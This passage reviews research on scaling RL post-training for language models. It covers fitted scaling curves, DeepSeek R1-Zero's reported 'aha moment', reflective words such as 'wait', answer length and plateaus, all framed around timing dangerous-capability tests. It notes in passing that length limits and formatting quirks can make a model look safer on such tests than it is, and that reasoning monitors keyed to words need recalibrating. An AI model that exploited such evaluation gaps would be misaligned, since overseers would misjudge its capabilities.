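Academic studies use much less compute but describe their methods. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, sorted from easy to hard, and repeated each configuration three times. They measured progress on 500 held-out problems from the same source.

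They fitted the share of wrong answers, L, to a power law:

log L = −k × log C + E

C is compute, E is a constant for each model, and k is the learning efficiency. They call the relationship log-linear, but both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line here means something different from a straight line under Ord's rule. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining errors by the same fraction, so the gain in points shrinks each time. The fitted values of k stay at or below about 0.12. With k = 0.1, a tenfold increase multiplies the share of wrong answers by 0.79. A model that gets 60% of its answers wrong would go to 47.7%, then 37.9%, then 30.1%, gaining 12.3, 9.8 and 7.8 points. Ord's rule would give 15 each time.

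Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicted the learning efficiency of the 72-billion-parameter model. They also fitted it to the early steps of a run and predicted the rest. Both predictions were close, with an R² (the share of variation that the formula explains) above 0.99, and the same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models equally well. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because each of its steps used less compute and it could take more of them.

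These results are limited evidence about frontier training because the runs reached only roughly 10²⁰ FLOP. By Epoch AI's conversion for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, that is around 100 H100-hours, compared with 140,000 for that model's RL stage. The formula also has no ceiling below 100%, so it doesn't account for the flattening that Khatri and colleagues saw in longer runs.

Mathematics scores were also a poor guide to other skills. The models improved on every mathematics benchmark, from school exercises to the AIME, but gained little in programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who tracked only mathematics would have had a smooth, well-fitted curve but no information about the other skills.

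Whether progress follows a smooth curve can depend on the choice of score, as earlier work on game-playing programs had shown. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained agents on simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a digit-recognition task. In the shooting game StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to earn 5 or 10 points, but not much more to earn 15 or 20, so the raw score climbs unevenly. The team replaced the score with intrinsic performance, the least compute needed to reach that score with a model of any size in the family. Measured this way, progress followed a power law in model size and in the number of interactions with the game, at least after an early transitional period.

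This solution doesn't help much with scheduling, because capability thresholds are defined as scores. To predict when an agent will earn 15 points in StarPilot, a developer would already need to know how much compute 15 points require, which is what they are trying to forecast. Tan and colleagues looked for a comparable measure for large language models and did not find one.

### How pretraining changes the slope

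The chess study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, is the most direct test of what happens to the line when the base model changes. Its team pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning written in chess moves, and then trained them by RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. For the RL analysis they ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL and fitted each with the straight line mentioned earlier:

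R(C) = Rref + B × (log₁₀C − log₁₀Cref)

Rref is the pass rate at a chosen reference amount of RL compute, and B is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in compute. This B is unrelated to the exponent in the log-sigmoid curve. The formula approximates that curve by a straight line with the curve's slope at a single point, so it holds only before the curve flattens.

Both numbers depended on pretraining. Models that predicted human moves better had higher pass rates after RL, and the rank correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute grew. The slope B rose with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and model size added a smaller effect. The formula predicted each run well from the others, provided the team supplied the measured pretraining loss. Strong models were already close to the maximum on easy puzzles, which made their slopes too low, so the team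 fitted the main results to puzzles of intermediate difficulty.

They repeated the test outside chess with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They took 14 checkpoints from a single pretraining run, between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, fine-tuned each on worked solutions and applied RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Longer pretraining again gave a higher score at the same RL compute and a faster gain as RL compute increased. One small model is limited evidence, but the finding is a problem for planning tests from the last model's curve. A developer who has measured a gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in RL compute on one base model should expect a larger gain on a better one, and the study does not estimate how much larger at frontier scale.

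In the study's chess runs, RL always raised the pass rate, but for the larger models Pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. Further pretraining often improved Pass@16 more than RL did. Meta reported growth in both the pass rate and Pass@16. If a dangerous skill followed the chess pattern, a user who could make 16 attempts would have had most of the benefit before RL began, and a test based on the pass rate would detect the danger only after it had arrived.

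### Ord's forecast and the models of 2026

Ord concluded that RL gains had required little extra compute only because RL started so small. Raising RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute increases total training compute by less than a tenth. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. He estimated that matching the gain from one GPT generation, about 100 times more pretraining compute, would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. In an October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he allowed for one more tenfold increase in RL before further scaling would greatly raise total compute. In the November paper, he allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

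The 2026 reports are consistent with the shape he described but can't confirm or refute his forecast. Neither Meta's announcement nor Microsoft's curves give RL compute in units that would let us calculate the points gained per tenfold increase. Meta also says its new pretraining recipe reaches the same capability as its previous model with less than a tenth of the compute, so a better finished model isn't evidence of better returns to RL. MAI-Thinking-1 already scores 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, which leaves no room for another 15 points, so continuing the forecast would require a harder benchmark with its own RL curve.

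The chess results are a reason to doubt that the slope Ord measured will hold at larger scale. In that study, the best share of compute to spend on RL grew with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model, and each tenfold increase in RL compute produced a larger gain when pretraining was better. Small chess models may be a poor guide to systems thousands of times larger, but Ord's rule rests on a single family of models from 2024 and 2025, which may all have shared a base model.

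Poor returns on RL compute would make safety testing easier because scores would rise more slowly. If a score rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a 20-point gain takes more than four doublings. At 30 points per tenfold increase, it takes just over two. A developer who schedules tests by Ord's figure should measure the slope again early in each new run and hold the later tests sooner if it is steeper.

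## How far ahead the fitted curves predict

A slope measured early in a run helps with scheduling only if it holds until the next test. Khatri and colleagues checked their forecasts on held-out problems from the same source as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, from a team at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a harder check, forecasting scores on five public benchmarks at up to nearly twice the compute used for the fit. Two of the benchmarks test skills other than mathematics.

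### A forecast to twice the compute

The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two GRPO runs. One run used 48,000 mathematics problems, and the other used the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems. The team fitted the log-sigmoid and log-linear curves to the scores up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350. The full runs had 1.75 times as many steps as the fitted portion but used nearly twice as many GPU-hours, because the answers grew longer during training.

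Three of the benchmarks covered mathematics (MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME), one covered programming (LiveCodeBench) and one covered planning (ACPBench). The two curves were often nearly indistinguishable up to step 200, then separated. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run flattened, and the log-sigmoid curve followed it better on the three mathematics benchmarks, on planning and on the average of all five, while the straight line overshot by a growing margin.

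The published coefficients for the 2024 AIME show how much the predictions depend on the choice of formula. The table uses about 4,000 GPU-hours as the end of the fitted range, an assumption that roughly matches the team's description.

| Run | S-curve at 4,000 | Line at 4,000 | S-curve at 8,000 | Line at 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 33% | 34% | 35% | 38% |
| Mathematics and programming | 44% | 45% | 46% | 52% |

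If the capability threshold in the mixed run were 50%, the line would predict a crossing at about 6,800 GPU-hours, and the S-curve would predict none, since its ceiling is 46.6%. A developer who trusted the line would have wasted some effort preparing for a crossing that was unlikely because the run was flattening. In the mathematics run, a developer who trusted the S-curve could have been unprepared for a crossing. With a threshold of 37%, the S-curve again predicts none, but the line predicts one at about 6,600 GPU-hours, and this run stayed closer to the line. Since the developer could not tell from the early scores which formula to believe, it is safer to plan around whichever predicts the earlier crossing.

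The evidence for this contrast is thin because it comes from one run of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, and with 32 answers to each, random variation in the answers alone can have a standard deviation of up to about 1.5 points. The two forecasts for the mathematics run differ by only about 3 points.

The team reports that both formulas fitted with an R² above 0.99 on average. Their table gives 0.85 to 0.99 for the individual benchmarks, with a mean of about 0.93, so the higher figure must describe the fit to the score averaged across all five. Averaging cancels much of the benchmarks' noise, and the team warns that a good fit to the average does not make each benchmark predictable. Forecasts held up well for mathematics and for the average but were brittle for programming and planning.

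The programming ceiling also depended on how the team measured compute. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% using GPU-hours and 38.0% using training steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the predicted remaining gain was almost 12 points with GPU-hours and about 1 point with training steps. On the two AIME tests, the same change moved the ceilings by less than 2 points. This check needs no new training, so a developer can easily run it before trusting a fitted ceiling.

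### Why both formulas fit the same run

The Berkeley team's explanation is that RL changes how often the model chooses each way of solving a problem. For each of 240 questions, they compared 16 answers from the base model with 16 from the mathematics-trained model, and used another language model to group the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 before RL to 2.66 after it. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, and after RL all 16 answers used just one of them, binary search.

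About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, but a strategy that the base model uses once in a hundred attempts would usually not appear in 16 samples.

The team turned this into a mathematical model with two stages. The program first picks a strategy from a fixed library, then writes an answer using it. Let u be the probability of picking a strategy that can work on the training problem. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model is very small, their equations reduce to:

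rate of change of u = r × [u(1 − u)]²

The constant r depends on the problem and the number of strategies. Learning is slow when u is near 0, because there are few successes to reinforce, and when u is near 1, because there are few failures left to correct. Learning is nearly eight times as fast at u = 50% as at 10% or 90%.

Under this equation, if u starts at 10%, it reaches 30% after a time of 9.7/r, 50% after 13.3/r, 70% after 16.9/r, 90% after 26.6/r and 99% after 121/r. Plotted against the logarithm of time, these points form an S. The developer can fit a log-sigmoid curve to a stretch of this S, and a straight line fits nearly as well if the stretch is short enough.

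To get from the training problem to a benchmark, the model uses log-odds, the logarithm of u/(1 − u):

change in log-odds on a test problem = c × change in log-odds on the training problem

The number c measures how much the two problems have in common in the model's internal representation. If c is 0, training does not change the model's choice of strategy on the test problem.

The team proved that either formula can match the benchmark score with an error that shrinks with the square of the range of u covered, so halving the range cuts the error to about a quarter. The proof needs strong assumptions:

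- There is only one training problem.
- All the workable strategies are equally likely to begin with, and so are all the unworkable ones.
- The answer-writing stage has finished learning and stays frozen.
- Elapsed training time stands in for compute.
- Training on the problem helps on the benchmark.

The frozen answer stage is the most restrictive of these for safety purposes. A model that learns to break into software probably has to get better at carrying out an attack as well as at choosing one, and the theorem doesn't cover improvement in carrying it out. Time is also an imperfect stand-in for compute when answers get longer, as they did in the team's runs.

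A few points is a fairer summary of the error bounds than the main text's figure of below 1% for ranges of up to 30 percentage points. In the team's appendix example, a range from 65% to 95%, the bounds are about 4.9% for the log-sigmoid curve and 1.75% for the straight line. These bounds apply only to the range already fitted. The theorems don't limit the error of forecasts beyond it, and the team writes that longer-range forecasts need separate validation.

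The equation can also produce the abrupt pattern. If u starts at 0.1% instead of 10%, it takes about 1,000 units to reach 10% and only 13 more to reach 50%.

### Changes to the data, the rewards or the length limit

Khatri and colleagues state their formula for a fixed model and fixed training data. In real runs the training data often changes, because developers add new tasks as they finish building them.

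The clearest evidence of how much this can matter comes from agents, models that act in software through a series of steps. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of an 8-billion-parameter model that used the same number of tokens and the same FLOP. The runs differed only in how they divided their data among tasks, environments (the programs or websites the agent works in) and repeated attempts, and in how detailed the rewards were. Their success rates ended 14 points apart. A curve of score against compute would predict the same score for both.

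The team then varied one kind of data at a time and fitted the following formula:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L is the negative logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of one kind of data, K is a constant and L∞ is the level that L approaches as D grows. The exponent α sets how quickly L approaches that level. In mathematics and programming, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts.

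Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time and could reach 70% with unlimited data of any one kind. Its success rate would rise to about 46% with twice as many environments, 44% with twice as many tasks, and 42% with twice as many attempts. The first two gains need almost no extra compute, because the total number of attempts stayed the same in those comparisons.

A run that continues on unchanged data mostly adds repeated attempts, which have the lowest exponent. A developer who fits a curve during that phase and then adds new environments should therefore expect faster progress than the curve predicts. In a separate breakdown, a different repository, app or website had an exponent of 0.44, compared with only 0.07 for new content inside a familiar environment, such as another bug report for the same code repository.

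He and colleagues compared separate runs rather than changing the data partway through one, and their largest model had 14 billion parameters. They claim only that the order of the exponents is robust, not their exact values, though the order held in all 21 settings they tried. Their results are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Changing the reward can act like a sudden increase in compute. When the team replaced a single reward for the final result with at least three checkable signals along the way, it had the same effect as collecting 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. If a developer tests at every doubling of compute and progress comes mainly from repeated attempts, that change could cover between half and all of the gap to the next test.

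Raising the limit on answer length is a similar case. Khatri and colleagues found a later midpoint and a higher ceiling with longer answers, but these results also came from separate runs, so they do not show how a model behaves just after the limit goes up.

Some changes during training don't harm a forecast because they follow a rule that applies from the start. In ScaleRL, the training program permanently dropped any problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts. The forecasts still held as the data changed because the early part of the curve already reflected this rule. After an unplanned change, the old curve no longer applies and the developer has no data yet to fit a new one, so that is a good time to run a test.

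### Collapse and run-to-run variation

A curve fitted to the early part of a run gives little warning of a later collapse. Khatri and colleagues ran several published recipes past the fitted range, and the forecasts matched later scores for the stable ones, such as ScaleRL and a recipe from the Chinese AI company MiniMax. But their own starting recipe would have looked predictable until it broke down.

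Ordinary variation between runs causes smaller errors, but their effect on the schedule depends on the slope:

timing error in doublings = error in points / points gained per doubling

In the Berkeley team's mathematics run, the fitted line for the 2024 AIME rose 3.9 points per doubling of compute. At that slope, a 2-point error shifts the predicted threshold crossing by about half a doubling, or about 43% more compute. On the steep part of the worked log-sigmoid example, where the model gains 12 points per doubling, the same error shifts the crossing by only about 12%. Slower progress therefore makes the date of a crossing harder to predict, though it gives the developer more time to react.

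### Abilities outside the training distribution

Dangerous capabilities are usually meant to fall outside the training distribution, since few developers would train a model on building weapons. The Berkeley team's wider tests give reason not to use progress in one field to forecast progress in another. The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and tested both models on other skills before and after.

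| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| Tool use (ToolUse) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| Science knowledge (Science) | 42.2% | 46.4% | 36.7% | 32.5% |

Both models improved on most of the mathematics benchmarks, but their scores moved in opposite directions on these four tests. The theory explains this with the number c and the library of strategies. Training on mathematics strengthens whichever strategies worked there, which may or may not suit the other task. The theory cannot forecast the result, though, because nobody can determine a real model's c or list its strategies before training.

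A model's score can fall even when it still has the skill. In one tool-use example, the trained Qwen model made the right call, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the checker marked it wrong. On a test for a dangerous capability, the same behaviour would make the model look safer than it is, though better elicitation might reveal the skill.

Forecasts of the pass rate can also miss what a user could achieve with many attempts. On BoxNet, a set of planning puzzles in which the model moves boxes to their targets, Gemma's pass rate fell from 9.1% to 7.3% after RL, but its Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen's pass rate on the 2024 AIME roughly doubled, from 15.7% to 33.5%, while its Pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. The fall in Qwen's Pass@1024 depends on a handful of problems and was not statistically significant in the team's own test.

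Forecasts outside the training distribution are more accurate when they account for the make-up of the training data. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) generated 458,752 tasks in 64 artificial apps and trained 849 models of four sizes on different selections of them. They scored the models on existing benchmarks with different apps and tools. Their formula predicted these scores from the number of apps, the number of tasks and the variety of the databases behind them. They fitted it to the three-quarters of runs that used the least compute, then predicted the rest, which used up to 16 times the largest budget in the fit. The average error was 0.029 on a normalised score, compared with 0.171 for a formula that used only the number of tasks.

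The sixteenfold forecast extends much further than the twofold forecasts for single RL runs, but this comparison makes the method look better than it is. Szot and colleagues trained their models to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, because running RL for every selection would have cost too much. They also predicted the final scores of separate runs, whereas a safety team needs to know how scores will change within one run. Their result supports the idea that a developer should record which environments a model has trained in more strongly than it supports the idea that RL scores are predictable sixteenfold ahead.

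RL without language models offers another partial comparison. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an agent that set a record of 54.0% on the game benchmark Craftax. Its developers used their fitted laws to guide its training, which took 10¹⁹ FLOP. The record suggests that the laws helped them choose a good configuration, but that is different from forecasting when the agent would reach a given score.

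None of these studies forecast a dangerous skill. To forecast the break-in model's skill, a developer would have to fit a curve to the break-in score itself. With the starting score measured before RL, the log-sigmoid curve still has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least three further tests, and revealing a poor fit takes more. Full tests are too slow to provide that many scores during a short run, so the forecast depends on a faster, automated version that the developer can run at many checkpoints. The developer would then run the full test only at the points where the faster one predicts a dangerous score.

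## Reported aha moments and whether they were sudden

A forecast from a few checkpoints is useful only if capabilities don't change abruptly between them. The best-known evidence of such a change is the "aha moment" that DeepSeek reported in the R1-Zero run. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still describes it as a "sudden acquisition of reasoning and reflection capabilities".

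### What DeepSeek reported

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025, later published in *Nature*) offers two pieces of evidence. The first is a passage that an intermediate version of R1-Zero wrote while looking for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges the result into a fourth-degree equation, then stops to write that it has had an aha moment and starts again step by step. The restart also begins by squaring both sides, and the printed passage ends before the answer. The passage shows the model going back over its work but not finding a better method.

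The other piece of evidence is a count of ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", which three human experts chose and DeepSeek tracked through training. Their combined frequency rose gradually, to between five and seven times its starting level. DeepSeek's claim of a sudden change rests on "wait" alone, which was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400.

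Even the gradual rise in reflective words is hard to interpret. The average answer grew about eighteenfold over the first 8,000 steps, so if DeepSeek counted reflective words per answer, they became rarer per token.

Accuracy did jump at almost the same point. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that this made both performance and answer length jump. It does not give the same explanation for "wait", but the two events are too close together to separate. Some of the jump may have happened without any new skill, because an answer cut off before it reaches a result scores zero.

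If the GPU-hours used per step grew in proportion to the step number, step 8,200 came after roughly 63,000 of the run's 101,000 GPU-hours. For a developer who tested at 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours, the jump would have fallen between tests. But the developer would have known when to expect it, because they chose when to raise the limit.

Reports of aha moments tend to conflate changes in style (the words and habits in the model's reasoning), length (the number of tokens it writes), and measured capability (its pass rate or Pass@N on a fixed set of tasks). A capability threshold is a score, so only a change in measured capability can cross it.

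### Where the reflective words come from

In the pilot study *There May not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for reflection in base models before any RL. They gave several models 500 mathematics questions and collected eight answers to each at ten temperatures (the temperature sets how random the choice of tokens is). Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, Microsoft's Rho-Math and DeepSeek-Math sometimes wrote phrases such as "recheck" or "let's try again", but Llama-3.1-8B did not.

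The pilot left out DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, but the same group tested it a few weeks later in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They combined a keyword search with the judgement of another language model, and counted a question if at least one of its eight answers showed reflection. V3-Base reflected on a fair number of questions, and some of its answers contained "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, so RL seems to have strengthened a behaviour that the base model already had.

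*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word "wait" through 120 models and checkpoints. The clearest history is for OLMo-3, whose developers released the model at every stage of training. "Wait" appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, a further round of training on selected data that here included worked reasoning.

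They also examined 18 RL runs starting from base models that almost never used the word "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. The table shows three of these runs and two starting from models that already used the word.

| Run | MATH-500 before RL | MATH-500 after RL | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after |
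|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, 32B | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 16.9% | 76.0% | under 0.01 | 0 |
| General-Reasoner, 4B (the exception) | 71.2% | 79.0% | under 0.01 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 RL-Zero, 7B | 52.3% | 84.9% | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B, first fine-tuned to write "Wait" | 41.0% | 77.6% | 7.52 | 0 |

The first row overstates the gain, because the prompt format suited the base model badly. The most informative result is in the last row, where Kou and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", then applied RL for 400 steps. "Wait" disappeared from the model's answers while accuracy nearly doubled. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so RL also favoured shorter answers. But the word disappeared just as completely in a control run with a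 much higher limit.

OLMo-3's RL run looks most like R1-Zero's. The frequency of "wait" climbed to a peak of 17.0 per 1,000 tokens at step 1,900, while the share of uses followed by the usual comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%. Kou and colleagues describe the fall as a change of level between steps 1,000 and 1,900, not a gradual trend, so style can evidently shift quickly during RL, at least in punctuation.

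Other runs changed more slowly. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Its average score on these puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more frequent over the first 1,800 steps, and the model was already reflecting and verifying by step 10. Xie and colleagues conclude that RL probably has no sudden aha moment. But their run started from a model already trained to follow instructions and capped answers at 4,096 tokens, so their result doesn't rule out a late spike like R1-Zero's after step 8,000.

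All the RL runs that Kou and colleagues studied used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, and they say frontier scale remains untested. The test of V3-Base is stronger evidence about R1-Zero.

### Why answers get longer

DeepSeek treats the growth in R1-Zero's answers as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer, but some of that growth can come from the training method. In their study of V3-Base, Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO, as originally defined, divides each answer's effect on the weights by the answer's length. In the earlier example of 16 answers, a wrong one had an advantage of −0.58. If it is 1,000 tokens long, each token receives a push of −0.00058, and if it is 10,000 tokens long, only a tenth of that. Long wrong answers therefore get the weakest correction per token, and wrong answers tend to grow longer. When the group trained a 1.5-billion-parameter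 model without this division or the division by the standard deviation, its answers grew less and its reasoning scores held up.

The reward scheme can even make answers suddenly longer. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers to reach a target. An answer scored 0 if the checker could not read it, 0.1 if it had the right format but the wrong result, and 1 if it was correct. Answers got shorter until step 88 and then suddenly longer, a pattern that researchers replicating R1-Zero had earlier taken for an aha moment. Up to step 88, the model was mostly learning to finish in time and use the right format, which shortened its answers. After that, it gained more reward by trying further combinations, which lengthened them. The reward rose steadily throughout, so a developer who plotted only length would have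 seen a sudden change that did not occur in the score.

In another run from the pilot, on mathematics, the number of reflective phrases didn't follow answer length either, which fell for about 1,700 updates and then rose.

*SRPO* (2025), from the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, reports a training run in which skill grew with hardly any change in answer length. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on different mixtures of problems. Training on mathematics alone made answers consistently longer, and the model carried its step-by-step habits over to programming. Training on programming alone raised the programming scores, but the answers stayed short, and the model often wrote code with little or no working first. A safety team that watched answer length for signs of growing skill would have had no warning from this run. Long reasoning was still useful, since training on mathematics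 first and adding programming later gave 38.7% on LiveCodeBench, against 35.1% for mixing them from the start.

The largest run with published details gives similar evidence. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied RL to a base model with a trillion parameters, about 63 billion of them active for each token. They designed the training to lengthen answers, giving long correct answers more weight and doubling the length limit every 800 steps, from 4,000 tokens to 64,000. On a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, a limit of 32,000 tokens produced much longer answers than one of 16,000 but only slightly more reward. They then had the trillion-parameter model select its shortest correct answers and remove whatever it judged redundant, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. The score on the 2026 AIME rose from 84.2% to 88.1%.

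But a tight limit can hide a lot of skill. The final model has three settings, and its score depends heavily on which one the user picks.

| Setting | Average tokens per answer | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,353 | 68.8% |
| Medium | 8,085 | 90.8% |
| High | 20,817 | 91.4% |

The weights are the same in all three rows. A tester who allowed only short answers would have measured a score 22 points lower than a user could get by changing a setting. If the tester relaxed the limit between two evaluation checkpoints, the score could jump by a similar amount with no RL in between.

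### Whether reflection makes the model more capable

If reflection explained R1-Zero's improvement, answers containing it should be more accurate. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each question on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, then compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. The comparison probably understates the value of reflection, since a model may reflect most when an attempt is already going badly. In the logic-puzzle run, Xie and colleagues found that answers containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" scored higher than answers without those words, while answers containing "recheck" scored lower.

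d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, gave the aha moment a formal definition. For a given problem and checkpoint, three conditions must hold:

- At every earlier checkpoint, the model's pass rate on the problem was below a set limit.
- At every earlier checkpoint, the model rarely changed its approach partway through an answer.
- At the current checkpoint, answers with such a change of approach are correct more often than the model's answers as a whole, by more than a set margin.

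They then looked for such events in over a million answers. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, and also trained the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle. Every 50 training steps, they sampled eight answers per problem at each of four temperatures and used GPT-4o to label changes of approach. Of all the answers, 6.3% changed approach and only 1.8% met the full definition.

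For the smallest model, answers with a change of approach were correct 2.6% of the time across all subjects, against 16.4% for other answers. This gap is misleading because, by the study's counts, about four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, where the model almost never succeeded. In mathematics, the model was right in 14.4% of answers with a change and 32.7% of those without. Comparing answers to the same problem and adjusting for temperature cut this gap from 18 points to about 8, so much of it arose because changes were more common on harder problems. On crosswords, answers with a change did better, 20.1% against 9.6%, though the difference was not significant after the same adjustments. The effect of changing approach did not turn positive later in training.

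The study gives inconsistent figures for the share of DeepSeek-R1's answers that contain a change of approach, at most 0.25% in one place and 4.96% in another. This makes it hard to apply the study's result to DeepSeek-R1, the model that started the discussion.

The labels are another source of doubt. GPT-4o agreed well with a majority of human raters on mathematics, but Kou and colleagues found that such agreement can hide a bias that changes during training. On 60 sentences from the start and end of OLMo-3's RL run, human experts judged that real revisions had risen from 1.3% to 15.9%. One language-model judge's labels showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while another's correctly showed a rise.

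More important for scheduling, the definition does not measure whether the pass rate jumped. Suppose a model has never got more than one of eight answers to a problem right, and has rarely changed approach. At the next checkpoint it gets four of eight right. It changes approach in four of the answers, and three of those are correct. Accuracy is then 75% with a change of approach and 50% overall, so this counts as an aha moment if the required margin is below 25 points. If the model instead gets all eight right without changing approach, there is no aha moment, although its pass rate has risen from at most 12.5% to 100%. A safety team would worry far more about the second case. The scarcity of aha moments in this study is therefore evidence against sudden insight within an answer, but very little evidence about sudden gains between checkpoints. The models also improved by only 4 to 8 points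 in mathematics, compared with R1-Zero's 62 points on the AIME.

Deliberate reconsideration did help. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the model answer again with an added instruction to reconsider, its mathematics score rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Users can easily add such an instruction, so a test without it would underestimate what they can elicit from the model.

Tang and colleagues report the strongest case for real emergence. They say their trillion-parameter model, with no human-written solutions to copy, spontaneously began to structure its reasoning into steps, check its own work and pursue several approaches in parallel. After the same first stage of RL, it scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME, against 65.3% for the 104-billion-parameter model. Studies of small models can't rule out that much larger ones develop habits that small models don't. The OLMo-3 results suggest a simple way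 to check, by counting the same habits in the base model's answers before RL.

Spontaneous behavior can still develop gradually. In the first 2,800 steps of the trillion-parameter run, reward and answer length both rose steadily, even though the length limit doubled three times. Tang and colleagues divide training into an early "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve new kinds of problem, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it solves them more reliably. If they are right, Pass@N should rise early and the pass rate later. The chess study described earlier found nearly the opposite for its larger models, with Pass@16 almost flat during RL. A developer can't assume either pattern and has to measure both Pass@N and the pass rate from the start of the run.

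### What a safety team can take from these changes

A sudden increase in a model's use of "wait" is no reason to bring a capability test forward, since models gained more than 50 points in mathematics without the word and kept their gains after it disappeared. The increase does matter for monitoring a model's reasoning. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into correct working and let OLMo-3 continue. Before RL, "wait" followed 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the error-free passages. After RL, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. A monitor that treats the word as a sign of doubt would need recalibrating for each checkpoint.

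Answer length is more directly connected to thresholds because the developer sets the limit. The developer can test the model just before and just after raising the limit, and can allow answers in dangerous-capability tests to be at least as long as those users will be able to get. This would have covered the jump that DeepSeek reported at step 8,200, however the other tests were spaced.

The remaining possibility is a gain in capability with no such outside cause. Nearly all of these runs trained models on tasks they could already solve some of the time, so there were successes to reinforce from the first step. The exception was Rush Hour, where the 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 0.00% and was at 0.01% after 950 steps. Counting reflective words can't show whether more training would have produced a sudden rise. Answering that requires studying long plateaus.

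## Long plateaus followed by a jump

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues followed one such plateau from beginning to end. To test whether RL can teach a language model a skill it completely lacks, they built DELTA, a collection of programming puzzles generated from templates, and chose a family of puzzles that their model never solved before training.

### The DELTA experiment

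The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small text-based programming language that could not have been in any model's pretraining data. A program has two kinds of part. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. A checker runs the program on a set of tapes.

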